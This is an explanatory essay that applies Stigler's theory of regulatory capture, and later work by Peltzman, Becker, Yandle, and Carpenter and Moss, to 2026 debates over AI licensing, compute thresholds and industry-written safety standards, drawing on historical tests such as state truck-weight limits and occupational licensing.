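# Stigler's capture theory applied to AI licensing, compute thresholds and safety standards

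## Capture theory and the AI rules it is used to judge

Regulatory capture occurs when the making or enforcement of regulation is consistently steered towards the interest of the regulated industry and away from that of the public. The best-known theory of it comes from a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and benefit from it. Critics now often allege capture in arguments about artificial intelligence, where their targets include proposals to license the builders of AI models, laws that apply only to very large models, and safety standards that AI companies help to write.

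A dispute from September 2026 is typical. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies had to slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic employees, and he asked for industry-wide safety standards, with government help where the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, responded almost at once. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks told the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes, to discipline AI developers instead of a system of government approval. He wrote that if the companies insisted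 on their own framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". The conservative columnist Erick Erickson made the same argument in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026).

Writers on the left were suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was a fool to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to assume that Amodei's worry was genuine, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow.

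### The theory Stigler attacked

For most of the twentieth century, economists viewed regulation more favorably than capture theory does. Their view, now called the public-interest theory, was that the state regulates to correct market failures, cases in which free exchange leaves the public worse off than it need be. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues trace this view to the British economist Pigou and list the usual failures: harms to people outside a transaction, monopoly, and buyers who know too little about what they are buying. The safety case for AI rules uses the same reasoning. A developer whose model helps a stranger build a biological weapon would bear only a small part of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it, and competition makes caution more expensive.

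Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, proposed that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that a firm able to direct the state's coercive power at others could gain subsidies, barriers to new rivals, curbs on substitute products and fixed prices. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which he estimated cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. Its defenders argued that national defence required domestic supplies in wartime. Stigler answered that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, since the Treasury would have kept the profits of excluding foreign oil. He took the choice of a quota as evidence that the policy was meant to benefit the oil industry.

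Stigler accepted that some regulation is thrust upon an industry and is clearly burdensome, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. He considered such cases exceptional and thought the same theory could explain them, because an industry without enough political strength may be "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes". But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point to the many costly rules that businesses have fought and failed to stop, including environmental and consumer laws of Stigler's own period, and observe that he offered no evidence of how often industries get their way. They also note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

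Others had noticed the pattern before Stigler. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first important federal regulator, because he expected the commission to grow more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Olney's letter inspired the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) described a life cycle of regulatory agencies. In his account, public anger leads to an agency's creation, and the agency regulates zealously at first. Then the public loses interest while the industry stays involved, and the agency comes to protect the firms it was meant to restrain.

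The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five firms. Each customer loses a dollar, too little to justify an afternoon spent reading about the rule, and can hope that someone else will protest. Each firm gains $20 million, enough to justify hiring a lobbyist. Stigler used Olson's logic to explain why an industry might obtain regulation in the first place, whereas Bernstein described agencies that come to favour the industry after they are created.

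### Three claims inside one accusation

When people call an AI rule "captured", they may mean that the industry asked for it, that the industry gained from it, or that the public lost by it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

The easiest question to settle is usually whether a company asked for a rule. Amodei did so publicly, and *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill among federal lawmakers. But asking for a rule is weak evidence that a company would gain from it. A company may want a rule because it fears something worse, because it would prefer one national law to many state laws, or because its managers believe what they say about the danger. Conversely, Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's model, writes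 in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, then play a large part in running it once it is adopted.

Gain is harder to assess, because competition depends on a firm's position relative to its rivals. Erickson argues in The Alpena News that large firms gain relative to small ones because audits are a fixed compliance cost, meaning one that does not grow with the size of the firm. A $2 million audit takes 0.02 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion and 20 per cent from a company with sales of $10 million. The large company loses $2 million but may still benefit overall if the small one leaves the market. This mechanism is real, but it would operate whether or not anybody had intended it, and under good safety rules as well as bad ones.

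To show that the public lost, a critic has to compare the rule with what would have happened without it. Suppose a testing requirement drives four small developers out of the market, three careless and one careful. The established firms have gained. Whether the public has gained too depends on how much harm the three careless developers would have done and how much cheaper or better AI would have been with all four in business. Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler for assuming, without showing, that the industry's interest and the public's were opposed.

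Stigler treated the claims as one because anyone can announce a good purpose. He thought the "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy, so that identifying who benefits from a law shows what it was for. The economist Roger Noll objected that this procedure can hardly fail. Every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some, and they will nearly always include a group with a trade association.

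### A standard of proof

Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, described capture as a much-abused idea and called for more rigour in its use. Carpenter and Moss (2014) make the most careful attempt to supply that rigour in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as a result or process in which regulation is consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must therefore prove three things.

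Anyone who alleges capture must give a defeasible account of the public interest, one specific enough that an opponent could show it to be wrong. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether that account should rest on the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or on the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests deriving it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works tolerably for an old agency with a clear mandate but badly for AI, where the dispute is often about the statute itself.

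Next, the accuser must show that policy moved away from the public interest, as described, and towards the industry's interest. There must also be evidence that the industry acted to bring this about, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift. Showing that firms had a motive or benefited is not enough, since they can benefit by accident, through official error or from a rule that also serves the public. Even Olney's famous letter proves little on this test, because it records only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the Interstate Commerce Commission to become, not what the Commission did.

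Carpenter and Moss concede that such a strict definition will miss some real capture, but they accept this because they think false accusations are far more common. The definition may still be too strict. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in New Rambler Review, calls it exceptionally demanding and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. The closest case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and admitted no new trunk carrier between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article. Even there, Carpenter and Moss find proof of the industry's intent and action elusive.

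By this standard, the charge against Amodei was premature in September 2026, because he had made a proposal but no policy had yet shifted. Sacks's own word, "bid", was accurate. The standard also requires that firms knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. An executive who sincerely believes that a profitable rule will prevent a catastrophe does not meet it, even if he is mistaken and his rivals go out of business. Critics who care mainly about the outcome may reasonably find that unsatisfying, but their complaint is then that the rule is bad, and they have to show that it is.

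### Degrees and directions of capture

Capture also comes in degrees. A regulation is captured when the industry's influence makes its net benefit to the public smaller than it would otherwise have been. Carpenter and Moss call the capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. They call it strong if the public would do better with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Weak capture therefore calls for repair, and only strong capture can justify abolishing the regulation or starting afresh.

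The test is based on results, so a regulator might act entirely from a wish to please the industry and still produce only weak capture, if the rule did enough good. Moss and Carpenter, later in the same volume, say that most and perhaps all regulatory systems are weakly captured, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common. Their judgement is based on case studies, mostly American, and nobody has made a count. For AI, the sign of *W* depends largely on how likely one thinks a disaster is. Two people can agree on every fact about who lobbied for a licensing law and who profited, yet disagree about whether its capture is weak or strong, because only one of them expects dangerous models.

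Stigler wrote about industries that acquire regulation, but firms can also use their influence to weaken it. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which rules or enforcement become less strict than the statute or the public interest requires. They think most of the plausible capture of recent decades has been of this kind. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators used it to exempt national banks and federal savings institutions from state mortgage laws. An AI company that campaigns against regulation is therefore as open to a charge of capture as one that campaigns for it, and both charges require the same proof.

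### The instruments

Proposals for AI law often combine several instruments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the whole industry. Capture theory has different implications for different instruments, so it helps to consider the main ones separately.

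An AI licence is permission that a firm must hold before it trains, releases or sells a model. It is the plainest form of entry control, the state's power to decide who may join an industry. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with licensing requirements and a new agency for AI, and a writer in the libertarian magazine Reason objected that it would benefit a handful of companies with billions invested and a long head start. A power to block is milder, because a developer may go ahead unless the regulator intervenes, whereas a licence makes the developer wait for approval. According to Merchant, citing a report in Politico, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

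A registration or reporting duty requires a developer to tell the authorities, and sometimes the public, who it is, which large models it has trained, how it tests them and what has gone wrong. The developer does not need anyone's permission. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is mainly a law of this kind. The duty becomes more demanding when outsiders must check the developer's reports, through a periodic audit or through evaluators who work in the company's offices, an arrangement Amodei compares to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. These duties do not legally bar anyone from the market, so any barrier to entry has to come from the cost of compliance.

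A compute threshold determines who owes such duties. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common estimate for current language models is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Legislators choose a figure, and the duties apply to models above it; some laws add a test of the developer's revenue. The purpose is to regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and exempt everyone else. Erickson fears that a federal approval process tied to model size would favour Anthropic over startups, but a startup below the threshold would owe nothing and would take on the duties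 only as it grew. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, had the opposite worry. In the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, she said that OpenAI asks for regulation of models above a particular threshold, which leaves out everything it already sells.

A technical standard is a written specification of how to do or test something, such as how to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Standards usually begin as voluntary documents written by committees of specialists, many of whom work for the companies concerned. They acquire legal force when a statute or regulator refers to them, so that a firm that follows the standard counts as having obeyed the law. Competitors who meet to agree on safety may also agree, openly or not, on how fast to compete. Customers have already sued over this,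 claiming that four companies coordinated a slowdown that may harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

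## Stigler's model and his own tests

Stigler analysed regulation as a market in which politicians supply it to industries that want it. These industries seek the state's power to coerce, since no private firm, however large, can levy taxes or forbid a rival to open for business.

### What an industry can ask for

Stigler listed four benefits: money, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products or in favour of complementary ones, and fixed prices.

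The most obvious benefit an industry can seek from the state is money. By 1968 the domestic airlines had received $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies, whether or not they carried mail, and American merchant shipping had received almost $3 billion since the Second World War. Stigler also included universities, which received more than $3 billion a year.

But a cash subsidy attracts new firms, which reduces each existing firm's share. Suppose Congress votes $100 million a year to an industry of five firms, so that each gets $20 million. If five more firms join, each share falls to $10 million, and newcomers keep arriving until joining is no longer worthwhile. The original five may therefore prefer a rule that keeps others out, even if it brings in less than $100 million at first, because they will not have to share the gains with newcomers.

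This is how Stigler explained why oil refiners obtained import quotas and not a subsidy. He estimated that $2.5 billion a year in cash, half of what the quotas cost consumers, would have pleased the refiners as much, but they would have had to split it with every new refinery. A tariff or a cash payment would have suited the owners of American oil wells just as well as quotas, because nobody can manufacture oil-bearing land. Stigler remarked in a footnote that if the government had consulted only the well owners, it would have auctioned the import rights instead of giving them away. In general, he expected an industry to prefer cash only where higher returns would draw in little new supply.

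Stigler therefore hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power "will seek to control entry". He thought a legal requirement to hold a certificate was far more effective at this than the tactics economists usually discussed, such as pricing low to scare off newcomers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which decides whether a new bank may have deposit insurance, had used that power to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 per cent. Regulators can also let newcomers in and then slow their growth. For example, a new savings and loan company could not attract deposits by paying more than the prevailing rate in its community. Carrigan and Coglianese add the grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement and so raises relative costs for later entrants.

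An industry may also want the state to restrict substitutes for its product and support goods that are used with it. Butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Airlines supported federal subsidies for airports, and building unions used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials.

Price-fixing matters because controlling entry may not be enough to keep profits high. A trucking firm with one licence can keep adding trucks, so even a closed group of licence holders can compete until their profits return to ordinary levels. Only a body with the power to punish price-cutters can stop that. The law gave banks such help by forbidding them to pay interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time.

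Some industries have little to gain from the state's services. Stigler doubted that anyone could restrict the supply of domestic servants, stop commuters from sharing cars instead of taking the bus, or fix the price of used cars when no two are alike. But he thought most industries would be willing to pay something for these services.

### Why politicians supply it

Stigler conceded that the industry gains less than everyone else loses. A democracy should therefore refuse such regulation, and he believed that voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote. He even said that a different result would contradict his theory. So he needed to explain why voters are neither asked directly nor informed.

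A traveller who chooses a plane over a train is in a sense voting, and does so only when travelling. A public decision to subsidise airlines also binds people who never travel, and everyone has to vote on it at the same time. Holding a referendum on each such question would be too expensive, so voters elect representatives and give them wide discretion. Voters then have little reason to find out how the representatives use it. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Sam Peltzman calls this rational ignorance, a term from the economist Anthony Downs.

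In the earlier example, a law benefits five firms at the expense of 100 million customers. If it raises the firms' profits by $100 million a year, the customers lose more than that, because higher prices drive some buyers away. A loss of $150 million a year would still be only $1.50 per customer.

Now suppose a $10 million campaign would raise the bill's chance of passing by 30 percentage points. Counting only the first year's profits, the campaign is worth $30 million to the industry, or $6 million to each firm. No firm would pay the whole $10 million alone, but if all five contribute, each pays $2 million for an expected gain of $6 million. Five firms can probably reach such an agreement. In an industry of 500 firms, each would be tempted to leave the campaign to the others, since it would benefit from the law whether or not it contributed. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Stigler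 admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how groups overcome it. He only conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign. In industries with very many members, such as farming, he thought a political party would do the organising itself.

Even a well-informed voter has only one vote to cast on many issues. Stigler observed that no representative could hold office on the combined support of people who oppose oil quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards, because those people do not form a coalition. They want different things, and most of them want one of the subsidies. The industries will also work to replace a representative who refuses them. Stigler described political channels as "gross or filtered or noisy", meaning that they transmit strong preferences, including those of many minorities, but not weak ones,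 even when a majority holds them.

A party that supplies the law wants votes and resources in return. Stigler defined resources broadly, to include campaign contributions, a businessman's time as head of a fund-raising committee, and jobs for party workers. He also guessed, without offering data, that legislative leaders receive much of their reward outside politics, and that this is why so many politicians are lawyers. He reasoned that anyone can plausibly hire a congressman's law firm, whereas a congressman who was a physician would have to take bribes.

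Peltzman saw the influence of votes in 1971, when he served on a government committee that wanted to let railways and truckers compete more freely. The Republican leader in the House of Representatives told everyone involved that most of the 435 members had a few truckers and a branch of the Teamsters union in their districts. Lobbying by these constituents had frightened many members, and the plan died. The truckers benefited from being present nearly everywhere. Stigler mostly stressed the opposite advantage, that people gathered in one place are easier to organise, but a group may need some of both.

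The price a party can charge is limited because an opposition party would do the work for less. There is also something like a minimum price, because campaign costs rise less than proportionally with an industry's size. Stigler therefore expected the smallest industries to be shut out unless they had some special advantage, such as being concentrated in a thinly populated district. Peltzman put Stigler's verbal argument into mathematics in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*.

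### Three limits on what industry gets

Industries do not obtain these favours in the form that would maximise their profits, partly because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. In an unregulated industry, a firm's influence on price and output is proportional to its share of production. Officials who hand out quotas also have to consider how much political trouble each firm can cause.

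The oil import quotas show how large the difference can be. In the second half of 1959, refineries in the smallest class, up to 10,000 barrels, received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input of petroleum. The percentage fell with each step up in size, to 8.5 for refineries of 30,000 to 60,000 barrels, 5.7 for those of 150,000 to 200,000, and 3.8 for those of 300,000 or more. The smallest refiners thus got three times as much per barrel processed as the largest. The largest also had to accept about a quarter less than they had received under an earlier voluntary plan. Stigler considered this pattern characteristic of industries with many firms.

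People who allege capture in AI usually assume that the biggest companies will win. Stigler's account of entry control gives them some reason to, but his oil figures are evidence against it. The relevance of those figures to an industry with only a handful of firms at the frontier is doubtful, given his proviso about the number of firms.

Regulatory procedure also reduces the gain. Regulators must hold hearings, follow rules and take their time, partly to protect themselves. Stigler cited Robert Gerwig's study of natural gas. The Federal Power Commission reviewed only gas sold across state lines, and Gerwig found that the reviews, including their delays, made this gas 5 to 6 per cent more expensive than gas sold within a state.

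Regulation also gives powerful outsiders a say in an industry's affairs. Broadcasters would have earned more if the government had allotted television channels purely by revenue, but many smaller communities wanted stations and got them. Railways that wanted to close an unprofitable line had to contend with the people along it. An industry has to weigh all three drawbacks before it seeks regulation, and for some industries they may outweigh the benefits.

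### Truck weights in the 1930s

Stigler's first statistical test concerns the maximum weights that American states set for trucks in 1932–33. Trucks had rarely left the cities before 1925. By 1930 they carried an estimated 4 per cent of freight between cities, measured in ton-miles, and the railways had noticed the competition. Stigler considered the railways' involvement in setting the limits indisputable in two states. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a payload of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

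For the rest of the country he tried to predict each state's limit from three facts about it. Where farmers owned many trucks, he expected a higher limit, because farmers were powerful and would insist on it. Where railways carried freight over long average distances, he also expected a higher limit, since trucks threatened railways mainly on short hauls. Finally, he expected states with better roads to allow heavier trucks, because the public would worry less about damage. He estimated one equation for four-wheel trucks and another for six-wheel trucks:

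limit = *a* + *b* × (farm trucks) + *c* × (length of rail haul) + *d* × (good roads)

| | Four-wheel trucks | Six-wheel trucks |
|---|---|---|
| States | 48 | 46 |
| Trucks on farms per 1,000 farm workers | 0.0336 (*t* = 3.99) | 0.0437 (*t* = 2.01) |
| Average rail haul, in miles | 0.0287 (*t* = 2.77) | 0.0788 (*t* = 2.97) |
| Percentage of highways with a high-quality surface | 0.2641 (*t* above 3) | 0.2528 (*t* = 1.15) |
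| R-squared | 0.502 | 0.243 |

The coefficients are in thousands of pounds. For example, an extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a four-wheel limit about 2,900 pounds higher. A *t* value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, a measure of its statistical uncertainty. By convention, a value of about 2 or more is considered unlikely to be due to chance. R-squared is the share of the variation between states that the three facts together account for.

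Kansas had 147 farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers and an average rail haul of 282 miles. For those values, Stigler's four-wheel equation predicts a weight limit of about 25,500 pounds. Kentucky had 20 trucks per 1,000 workers and an average haul of 228 miles, which gives about 20,000 pounds. The actual limits were 24,000 and 18,000 pounds, so the equation somewhat overestimates both but comes close to the difference between them.

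Stigler wrote that all three variables were statistically significant, which is true for four-wheel trucks but not for six-wheel trucks. In the six-wheel equation, the t-value for roads is 1.15, well short of significance, and the one for farm trucks is borderline. That equation also leaves three-quarters of the variation in weight limits unexplained. It excludes Texas and Louisiana, where he thought the railways' influence was clearest, because their limits applied to payload and he could not convert them to total weight.

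The length of rail haul, which matters most for Stigler's argument, does pass in both equations. But Carrigan and Coglianese, following Daniel Carpenter, suggest that it may stand for population density. Sparsely settled states need longer rail hauls, and a heavy truck endangers fewer people on an empty road, so a legislature that cared only about safety might produce the same correlation. Stigler's data partly support this. Wyoming, Arizona and Kansas had some of the longest hauls, and Rhode Island and Connecticut some of the shortest, although hauls were also short in Vermont and Maine, which were sparsely settled. Stigler did not include density in the equation, although he could have.

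Trucking was the regulated industry, but it did not acquire these limits. If Stigler is right, the railways did. The test therefore bears directly on his claim that industries use the state against substitutes, but only indirectly on his claim that regulated industries acquire their own regulation. It also does not set private interests against the public interest, because the road variable represents the public's concern about damage. In the four-wheel equation, that concern seems to have mattered along with the interests of farmers and railways, although Stigler allowed that states may instead have built better roads where trucks were more useful.

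### Which occupations got licences

Occupational licensing comes closer to his main thesis, because the regulated workers may themselves have wanted the regulation. Practising without a licence is a crime, so licensing is an effective barrier to entry. States grant most licences, so Stigler could compare licensing across states.

Stigler proposed four characteristics that should help an occupation obtain licensing. A large occupation has more votes. A well-paid one has more to gain, if licensing raises incomes by roughly the same proportion in every occupation. One that is concentrated in big cities can organise more easily and has less trouble with free riders. The last characteristic is the lack of an organised opponent. A barber's customers each lose only a little and will not organise against licensing, but if an occupation works for a single industry with few employers, those employers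 will oppose it in the legislature.

Stigler then tried to predict the year each state first regulated entry to each of eleven occupations, from physicians to beauticians. He used two of the four characteristics, the occupation's share of the state's labour force and the fraction of its members who lived in large cities. If his theory was right, states where these were higher should have regulated the occupation earlier.

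The results were weak. Stigler counted nine of the 22 coefficients as statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. Two of the nine have *t* values of 1.94 and 1.70, so only seven are significant by the usual convention. That is still more than chance would be likely to produce, since about one in 22 would be expected. But more than half the coefficients were not significant, and many of those had the wrong sign. R-squared ranged from 0.329 for veterinarians down to 0.007 for embalmers. Stigler wrote that the results "are not robust". When he pooled the occupations, city concentration had a clear effect (*t* = 4.00) and size had none (*t* = 0.59). He blamed crude data. His figures for barbers, for example, came from the 1930 census, though 14 states had licensed barbers by 1910.

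Stigler found some evidence about how customers' opposition affects licensing in the case of veterinarians. They were the only occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later.

He also compared ten licensed professions with seven unlicensed ones, using figures for 1960. The licensed professions earned more, averaging $8,741 a year against $5,768. Only 39.7 per cent of their members worked for somebody else, against 88.5 per cent in the unlicensed professions. Stigler had predicted this difference in employment because business employers have a reason to fight licensing. No occupation with a national market, such as college teaching or engineering, was fully licensed. If one state restricts the supply of engineers, employers recruit elsewhere, so a licence in that state is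 worth little.

Professional nurses are a large exception to the striking pattern of employment, because they had licences even though 91 per cent of them worked for others. The gap in income is harder to interpret. Licensing is supposed to raise incomes, so incomes in 1960 can't show whether well-paid occupations got licences or licences made occupations well paid. Stigler assumed that the gap existed before licensing. Size and city concentration, his two predictors in the earlier test, made no difference to which professions had licences. He claimed only "a modicum of additional support".

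### Later work on the same question

A rival explanation is that states licensed the occupations, and in the places, where the public most needed protection. In 1890, someone new to a city probably knew less than a villager about which doctors to avoid, so even benevolent legislatures might have introduced licensing earlier in more urban states. Law and Kim (2005), in *Specialization and Regulation*, compared this explanation with industry capture, also for eleven occupations. They concluded that, at least for the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century, the need to protect ill-informed customers fitted the evidence better than capture did.

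The link between an occupation's size and its regulation can also be explained without capture. Mulligan and Shleifer, in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, start from the fact that setting up and running a regulatory body has a fixed cost, however many people it covers. A state with 5,000 pharmacists can therefore justify a pharmacy board more easily than a state with 50, whether or not the pharmacists lobby for one.

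*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) uses much better data than Stigler had, tracing licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. For laws passed before 1940, its results nearly reverse Stigler's pooled ones. States with more practitioners of an occupation regulated it earlier, but more urban states did not, after controlling for the number of practitioners. The two tests are not identical, because the paper measures how urban the state was and Stigler measured how urban the occupation was. The result for occupation size gives Stigler's theory some support that his own tests did not, though Mulligan and Shleifer would also expect it.

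Two other results distinguish the explanations more clearly. The researchers scored occupations by how much risk their tasks might pose to the public and found that states licensed riskier work more often and earlier, which favours the public-interest theory. They also estimated the competition workers faced from recent immigrants, based on where earlier immigrants from the same countries had settled and what jobs they had taken. Regulation came sooner where that competition was stronger, as expected if established workers wanted protection from it. In the June 2026 revision of the study, Carollo and colleagues attribute licensing to both public and private interests.

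They also retell a possibly apocryphal story in which a governor asks the members of a trade whether they want a licence to protect the public or to raise their prices. Their spokesman smiles and replies that "we're interested in a little of each". The story comes from a 1952 report by the Council of State Governments, which is also where Stigler got his licensing dates.

### From correlation to influence

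In both tests Stigler measured interests and rules and found that they were somewhat correlated. He did not observe anyone exerting influence. His equations include no measures of lobbying, contributions or legislative votes, only measures of conditions under which he thought influence would succeed. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, find the same problem in several generations of later research, much of which establishes only a partial correlation between what regulators or legislators decided and what an industry wanted.

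Carpenter has shown why that gap matters, using a model he published in 2004 and describes in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues. In the model, a neutral regulator approves new products from old and new firms. It has seen more of the old firms' products, so it is less uncertain about them and reasonably trusts those firms more. This gives the old firms a lasting advantage that looks like favouritism, even though nobody has lobbied for it. Carpenter and his colleagues later found that this model fitted the behaviour of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines, far better than Stigler's did.

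In a 1975 book, Stigler wrote that his theory would be contradicted if a group with smaller benefits and higher costs of political action dominated one with larger benefits and lower costs. This is a real test, but it is demanding because it requires estimating what each side stood to gain and what it would have cost each to organise. Stigler had neither estimate for the railways and the truckers.

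The study by Carollo and colleagues comes closer to measuring influence than Stigler did. They collected the founding dates of 411 state professional associations in nine occupations. Within five years of an association's founding, a state was about 20 percentage points more likely to regulate the occupation, with no upward trend beforehand. The founding of national associations made little difference, which suggests that local organisation mattered. They found no effect for civil engineers, whose national society at first opposed licensing. Many of the associations were open about their purpose. The Maryland nurses, who organised in 1903, described state registration three years later as the main early work of all the nurses' societies. This is good evidence that professions asked for regulation and that asking worked. The founding dates don't show whether patients were worse off with registered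 nurses.

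## Later models: compromise, coalitions and hidden information

Until Congress created Amtrak, American regulators made railways run passenger trains on routes the companies wanted to drop. Stigler counted such obligations among the drawbacks of regulation, but the legal scholar Richard Posner thought they were a bigger problem for the theory. Brookings' *Summary of the Papers* (1989) recounts his point that regulation often subsidises particular groups of customers, which is odd if producers control it. Later economists kept Stigler's assumption that politicians and firms pursue their own interests but drew different predictions from it.

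### How much to give the industry

In 1976 Sam Peltzman, once Stigler's doctoral student, modeled a politician who needs the support of both customers and firms. The politician chooses a price, *p*. Support, M(*p*, π), falls as the price rises, because customers vote, and grows with the industry's profit, π, because firms help the politicians who help them. Profit depends on the price, so π = f(*p*).

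Raising the price by a dollar changes support in two ways. Annoyed customers withdraw some, an amount written M_p, which is negative. Profit changes by f_p, and each extra dollar of profit brings in M_π of support. The politician stops where the two effects balance:

M_p + M_π·f_p = 0

Since M_p is negative and M_π is positive, f_p must be positive, which means profit would still rise if the politician set a slightly higher price. A monopolist would keep raising the price until profit stopped rising, so the political price is below the monopoly price. It is above the competitive price as long as the first dollars of profit win more support than the first small price rise loses.

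Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units and production costs nothing, so that competition would drive the price to zero. Profit is π = *p*(100 − *p*). Let support be M = π − *w*·*p*²/2, where *w* is the political weight of customers. Then M_p = −*wp*, M_π = 1 and f_p = 100 − 2*p*, and the condition gives *p* = 100/(2 + *w*). If customers have no weight (*w* = 0), the price is 50, the monopoly level, and profit is 2,500. If *w* = 2, the price halves to 25, but profit falls by only a quarter, to 1,875. Small cuts from the monopoly price reduce profit very little. Cutting the price from 50 to 49 costs the industry one dollar and saves customers about 50. A politician who gives customers any weight will therefore set the price below the monopoly level.

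With the same numbers and *w* = 2, support is zero at a price of 0 or 50 and peaks at 1,250 when the price is 25. This suggests that politicians will want to regulate cut-throat industries and outright monopolies, where they can win a lot of support. They have little to gain from regulating an industry where a few rivals already charge 30, because support there is 1,200 without regulation.

The AI rules under debate do not set prices, so *p* has to stand for whatever the public gives up, such as a wider choice of products or some protection from accidents. On this reading, even a law full of duties that AI companies dislike may reflect their influence, because they may have accepted some of those duties in exchange for provisions they wanted.

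### Waste as a limit

In 1983 Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, shifted attention from the politician to the competing interest groups. In his model, groups spend money and effort on political pressure, and the losing side pays for whatever the winning side gains. The losing side also pays for waste, meaning losses that benefit nobody. In the example above, the waste equals *p*²/2, so it grows faster than the price. Raising the price from 0 to 1 costs customers $99.50 and brings the industry $99. Raising it from 24 to 25 costs them $75.50 and brings the industry $51, and raising it from 49 to 50 costs them $50.50 and brings the industry $1. As the transfer grows, the losers' reason to resist increases relative to what the winners can still gain.

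Brookings infers that most competitive industries have no price regulation because it would waste too much and provoke opposition. It also infers that regulation is more likely where a market has failed, because correcting the failure creates value that politicians can share out. Suppose a testing law for AI models costs customers $100 million a year in higher prices, brings established developers $60 million and prevents $70 million of harm to the public. The public's net loss is $30 million instead of $100 million, so people have less reason to fight the law. If Becker is right, firms will most easily obtain rules that do some good. Evidence that developers profited from a safety law would then be little help in judging whether the law was worth having.

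The argument depends on the losers pushing back. Ando tested this in *Do interest groups compete?*, using data on pressure over additions to the American endangered species list. The groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but Ando found no evidence that either side changed its pressure in response to the other's. The study covers only one kind of decision, and an unusual one, but it gives reason to doubt that opposition will appear automatically whenever a rule becomes wasteful.

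### Bootleggers and Baptists

Peltzman and Becker gave only a small role to people who support a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle gave them a larger one after working in government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal rules and expected to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, but he was more surprised that companies did not always oppose the costly rules and that some feared he might succeed in getting rid of them.

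Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), used the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the closures removed their legal competition for a day. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a public reason to act, and the bootleggers had resources that politicians need. Yandle expected industries to do best where the public has a serious worry and the "solution" happens to redistribute money.

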